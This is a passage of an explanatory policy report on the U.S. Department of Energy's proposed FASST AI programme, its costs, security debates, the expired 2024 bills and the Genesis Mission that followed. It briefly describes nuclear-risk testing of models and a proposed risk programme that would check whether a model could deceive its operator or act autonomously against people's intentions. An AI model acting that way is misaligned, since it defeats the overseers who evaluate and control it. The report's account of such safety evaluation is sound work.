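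Hosting also left some of the laboratories' problems unsolved. In the 2026 discussion that OpenAI published, one of the two directors said the laboratories were still "not at the scale we need to be", 16 months after Mason had told Congress the same thing. A better model would not fix the hardware problem that Budil raised, whether DOE or a company trained it. She complained that the laboratories buy "really smart machines" for classified work and then have to remove the parts that communicate, which can make it impossible to get the data out.

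### Could DOE keep dangerous knowledge safe?

Fu told the Senate in September 2024 that DOE had been "extremely focused" on research security since the Manhattan Project. Budil described how Livermore manages access to people, places, technologies and information so that secret and open research can happen on the same site.

This experience matters for AI because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. If a laboratory trained a model on weapons designs, a thief who copied the weights might extract some of the secrets, so the laboratory would have to guard the weights as closely as the designs. That is a good reason to keep such a model inside a weapons laboratory, and it applies equally to a company's model that staff have trained further on classified records.

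Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, disputed that DOE was good at keeping secrets. At the September hearing he cited a 2022 report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm. He said it showed that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021, and that these researchers had helped advance Chinese military technology after returning home. He also accused DOE of hiding its failures. Congress had ordered a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories, and the contractor MITRE delivered an unclassified report in April 2023. According to Barrasso, Granholm then classified it, and the department refused his request to declassify it.

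Barrasso asked Fu why DOE still collaborated with researchers at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties. She replied that DOE, as a government agency, had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with them. She added that the laboratories screened foreign nationals, restricted work on sensitive technologies and banned staff from joining talent-recruitment programmes sponsored by foreign governments. This only partly answered his question, because researchers can collaborate without an agreement between the department and a university.

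The third witness, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy American Policy Ventures, gave DOE more credit, saying it was ahead of other agencies and had already gone beyond new White House guidance on research security. But according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, he also said existing rules did not adequately cover research partnerships with companies. That gap matters for FASST, which depended on such partnerships, and for arrangements like the one on Venado.

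Barrasso's objection is serious for the open-science half of FASST, where foreign researchers could work with the data and models. It applies less to models on classified networks, which those researchers generally cannot enter. It also doesn't show that AI companies are safer. Barrasso's own example of AI theft was a former Google engineer whom prosecutors had charged with stealing the company's supercomputing software. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's concern outlasted FASST's main sponsors. The committee held another hearing, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), eight days after Mason and Budil testified in the House.

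Mason acknowledged that secrecy had limits. He wrote that the government could classify research and stop knowledge from spreading in the early nuclear era, but that other countries were now advancing AI whatever the United States did. DOE can't classify a model that somebody else has trained, though it can guard its own records.

### Testing models for nuclear risk

Fu told the Senate that the NNSA had been evaluating other developers' models, both open ones, which anyone can download, and proprietary ones, since before President Biden's 2023 executive order. She said DOE was also working on an agreement to share this expertise with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI. The FASST bill would have added to this work. Manchin said it would have the laboratories verify the safety of new language models and set up a programme to evaluate risks.

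In general terms, specialists question a model about nuclear weapons and judge whether its answers would give someone meaningful help beyond what they could easily find elsewhere. An AI company can't do this well alone because, without classified information, its staff may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. A weapons scientist can make that judgement and tell the company how serious the problem is without revealing which details were right. The company can then train the model to refuse such questions or add filters that block them.

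DOE's nuclear-security expertise is the hardest to replace, and it supports the case for testing AI models. Mason went a little further, telling Congress that to know how adversaries might use AI at scale, "we must also be using the most recent frontier models". He wanted classified facilities where the laboratories could quickly try out new systems. But the laboratories would have to get the latest systems from the companies that make them, and a public model would not remove that dependence.

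## How much money, staff and computing would FASST have needed, and what became of it?

The $12 billion figure for FASST comes from U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced on 10 July 2024. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. The senators did not explain in the bill how they arrived at that number. Stevens gave no cost estimate when he presented his plan about six weeks earlier. According to AIP, he said only that it would "fit" within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan Senate roadmap had proposed for non-defence AI research. The $12 billion is therefore the spending the bill's sponsors proposed, not DOE's own costing.

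Passing the bill would not have given DOE any money, because Congress funds programmes in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, a law that permits a programme and sets a spending level. It then provides the money through an appropriation, a separate law usually passed each year. Appropriators often provide less than the authorised amount, and sometimes nothing.

Still, $2.4 billion a year would have been a big change for DOE. The department had requested $455 million for AI-related projects in fiscal 2025, which was 53% more than it spent in fiscal 2023. The bill would have permitted over five times the request and about eight times the 2023 spending. Stevens was right that FASST would fit within the $32 billion in the Senate roadmap, since $2.4 billion is only 7.5% of that amount, although the $32 billion was only a proposal.

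The $2.4 billion was small compared with what companies were spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together reported well over $200 billion of capital spending in 2024, and early in 2026 they forecast more than $600 billion for that year. The sum is about 1% of the first total and less than half of 1% of the second, though both totals overstate spending on AI because they include ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

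### Staff and machine time

Stevens estimated that DOE would need "on the order of 2,000 more staff", with around 100 people developing and evaluating each model. His 11 example models would therefore have taken about 1,100 people. The remaining 900 or so seem few for everything else, including converting DOE's data. If each person cost $350,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads (a rough assumption), 2,000 staff would have cost $700 million a year, a little under a third of the authorised sum. The Senate bill would have required DOE to hire and train only 500 new researchers.

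He also thought DOE would need enough computing for "something like 200,000" researchers to use the finished models each day, a figure he based on the laboratories' staff and the outside scientists who use their facilities. Unlike a training run, which ends after some months, this use would take computing power every day and occupy machines that could otherwise train the next model.

Stevens warned that FASST could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, and Lockwood's estimates support that warning. They imply that training each trillion-parameter model would have taken at least six to 12 months on Frontier. If all 11 models had been that large, training them one after another would have occupied Frontier for at least five and a half to 11 years. Using Aurora as well might have roughly halved that time. Many of the models would probably have been smaller,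 but the estimate leaves out failed runs and early experiments.

### What $12 billion could have bought

A cluster of 100,000 processors, like the one xAI started up in 2024, costs about $4 billion at a rough $40,000 per processor, including the network and the building. Stevens' 2,000 staff would have cost about $3.5 billion over five years on the assumption above, and the bill reserved at least 10% of the money, or $1.2 billion, for education and training. That would have left about $3.3 billion for data, electricity and replacement chips. With full funding, DOE could have paid for one machine comparable to the largest AI clusters of 2024 and the staff to use it.

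FASST could not have stayed at the frontier for long. The bill defined "frontier AI" to cover models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", so the standard would have risen whenever a company released a better model. The bill would have authorised the same sum each year for five years, while the companies' spending more than doubled in two years.

Buying access would have been far cheaper. In late 2024 OpenAI's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month, so plans for all 200,000 of Stevens' users would have cost $480 million a year, a fifth of the authorised amount. These plans would not have included models trained on DOE's unpublished data or cleared for classified work, but DOE would have had over $1.9 billion a year left to spend on both.

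### The bills in Congress

The Senate bill gave DOE 180 days to set up FASST and three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. It also required at least eight AI research centres, each inside a national laboratory and receiving at least $30 million a year. Another programme would have evaluated the risks of AI, including whether a model could help produce nuclear weapons information, deceive its operator or act autonomously against people's intentions. Other sections, such as one on using AI to speed up permits for energy projects, had little to do with FASST.

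The drafting was a bit careless in defining "foundation model", the central product. To qualify, a system needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to be capable, perhaps after modification, of tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The drafters took this definition almost word for word from Biden's 2023 executive order, which used it to identify potentially dangerous models. The seven-billion-parameter model that the AuroraGPT team started with would not have qualified, nor would a very large climate model that posed no such risk.

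The sponsors supported the bill for somewhat different reasons. In the announcement from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save money and time. Murkowski mentioned science, but she also wanted faster permits for large energy and mineral projects in Alaska.

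The chip and computer makers whose letter Manchin later submitted had a more direct interest. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had built DOE's exascale machines with processors from AMD or Intel, and the bill told DOE to buy more high-performance computers. The laboratories stood to gain too, because only they could apply to run the eight centres. Supporters with these interests could still be right, but the letter is stronger evidence that the companies wanted DOE's orders than that DOE was the best place to build frontier models.

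Representatives Brandon Williams and Suzanne Bonamici introduced a much cheaper House version on 18 September 2024. FedScoop's *Energy Department's AI R&D work gets a boost in bipartisan House bill* reported that it would authorise the activities in FASST, but the name does not appear in U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have authorised $300 million for each fiscal year from 2025 to 2030, or $1.8 billion over six years. The annual amount was an eighth of the Senate's and less than DOE had already requested for AI in 2025. The programme would also have differed from the Senate's, with at least two research institutes instead of the eight centres, and with universities and companies able to compete for research awards. The House Science Committee advanced the bill a week later, the last action listed in AIP's *Department of Energy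 AI Act of 2024* (2024).

By November the Senate bill no longer included the $12 billion either. The amended *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Manchin reported from committee on 21 November, kept the eight centres and the 500 researchers but removed the $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million minimum for each centre and the 10% share for training. DOE would have had nearly all the same duties but no stated level of funding. According to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the committee did not publish a written report with the amended bill that might have explained why it removed the money.

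One addition followed Barrasso's complaints about research security. It required DOE's counterintelligence office to assess the risk from certain foreign visitors to the laboratories. According to the bill text, about 40,000 foreign citizens had received access in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. This was the only section of the amended bill that still authorised appropriations.

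Neither chamber voted on its bill, and both bills expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Lockwood wrote that he could not give a schedule for FASST because it was unfunded as of November 2024. Biden's executive order had provided no new money, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put DOE in charge. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that members of his administration compared its scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion today, and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Genesis had no defined budget at launch, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific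 research* (Kovac, 2026), so the comparison reflected ambition more than a plan. Even the $12 billion proposed for FASST, which never passed, would have been well under half the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

Genesis had a more senior advocate than FASST usually did. Its director is Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, whereas Fu ran a single office and Stevens was an associate laboratory director. Genesis's stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

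DOE's own money came in modest amounts. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the first $320 million went largely to projects at national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne. In July 2026 Gil announced over $250 million from DOE's budget for research awards, according to AIP. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that the department added $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers in October. These awards total about $825 million, roughly a third of what the original Senate bill would have authorised for one year. The total excludes supercomputers, and some awards may run for several years.

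In October 2026, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission Consortium, the programme's hub for work with industry (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total happens to match FASST's proposed annual budget, but the companies are giving AI tools and computing credits, which let scientists use the companies' models and machines. DOE can't use credits to pay staff or buy a public supercomputer.

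The donors included OpenAI and Anthropic, which is also some evidence against Lockwood's view that leading AI developers had little reason to work with DOE. But donating credits probably takes much less of their staff's time than building a model with the laboratories would.

Other agencies have promised larger sums. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, drawing on the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so at least part of the money would come from other science.

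In its fiscal 2027 budget request, DOE asked for more supercomputing but proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, according to Zhang (2026), *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* reports that DOE wanted to move $1.2 billion from the Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum computing. Without that transfer, the request for the Office of Science would have been $8.34 billion, about 1% more than the $8.25 billion Congress had provided the year before. In their bill, House appropriators gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion and the new office nothing.

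Gil said that his efforts would last only if Congress appropriated more for research and passed a bipartisan law establishing Genesis (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). He was still asking for more money in November 2026 (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). The same week, he rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

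### What Genesis kept from FASST

Most of FASST's four pillars survived the change of name. Data is still a priority, and part of the $5 billion is for specialised scientific datasets. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Gil stressed the need for more data and computing power.

Gil's plans for computing are also close to Stevens'. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), he called for "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to complement the machines DOE uses for high-precision simulation. His plans also include quantum computers, which he wants AI agents to connect with conventional ones in "an internet of science".

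The models pillar changed most. Gil still lists frontier models tailored to science among the results by which people should judge Genesis, so DOE has not abandoned the idea. But the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) replaces the promise of the world's most powerful scientific "AI systems" with a promise of "the world's most powerful scientific platform". A platform can run anyone's models, and the companies' pledges make it likely that scientists will do much of their work with commercial ones.

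Work on applications grew a great deal under Genesis. DOE published 26 scientific and technical challenges in February 2026 and had selected 297 projects by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Large teams had to include a private partner. Companies took part in more of the first 278 team awards than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations did. Genesis has also spread to more than a dozen federal agencies, whereas FASST belonged to DOE alone.

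No law passed under FASST's name requires DOE to open the eight centres, hire the 500 researchers or run the AI risk programme that Manchin and Murkowski proposed in their Senate bill.
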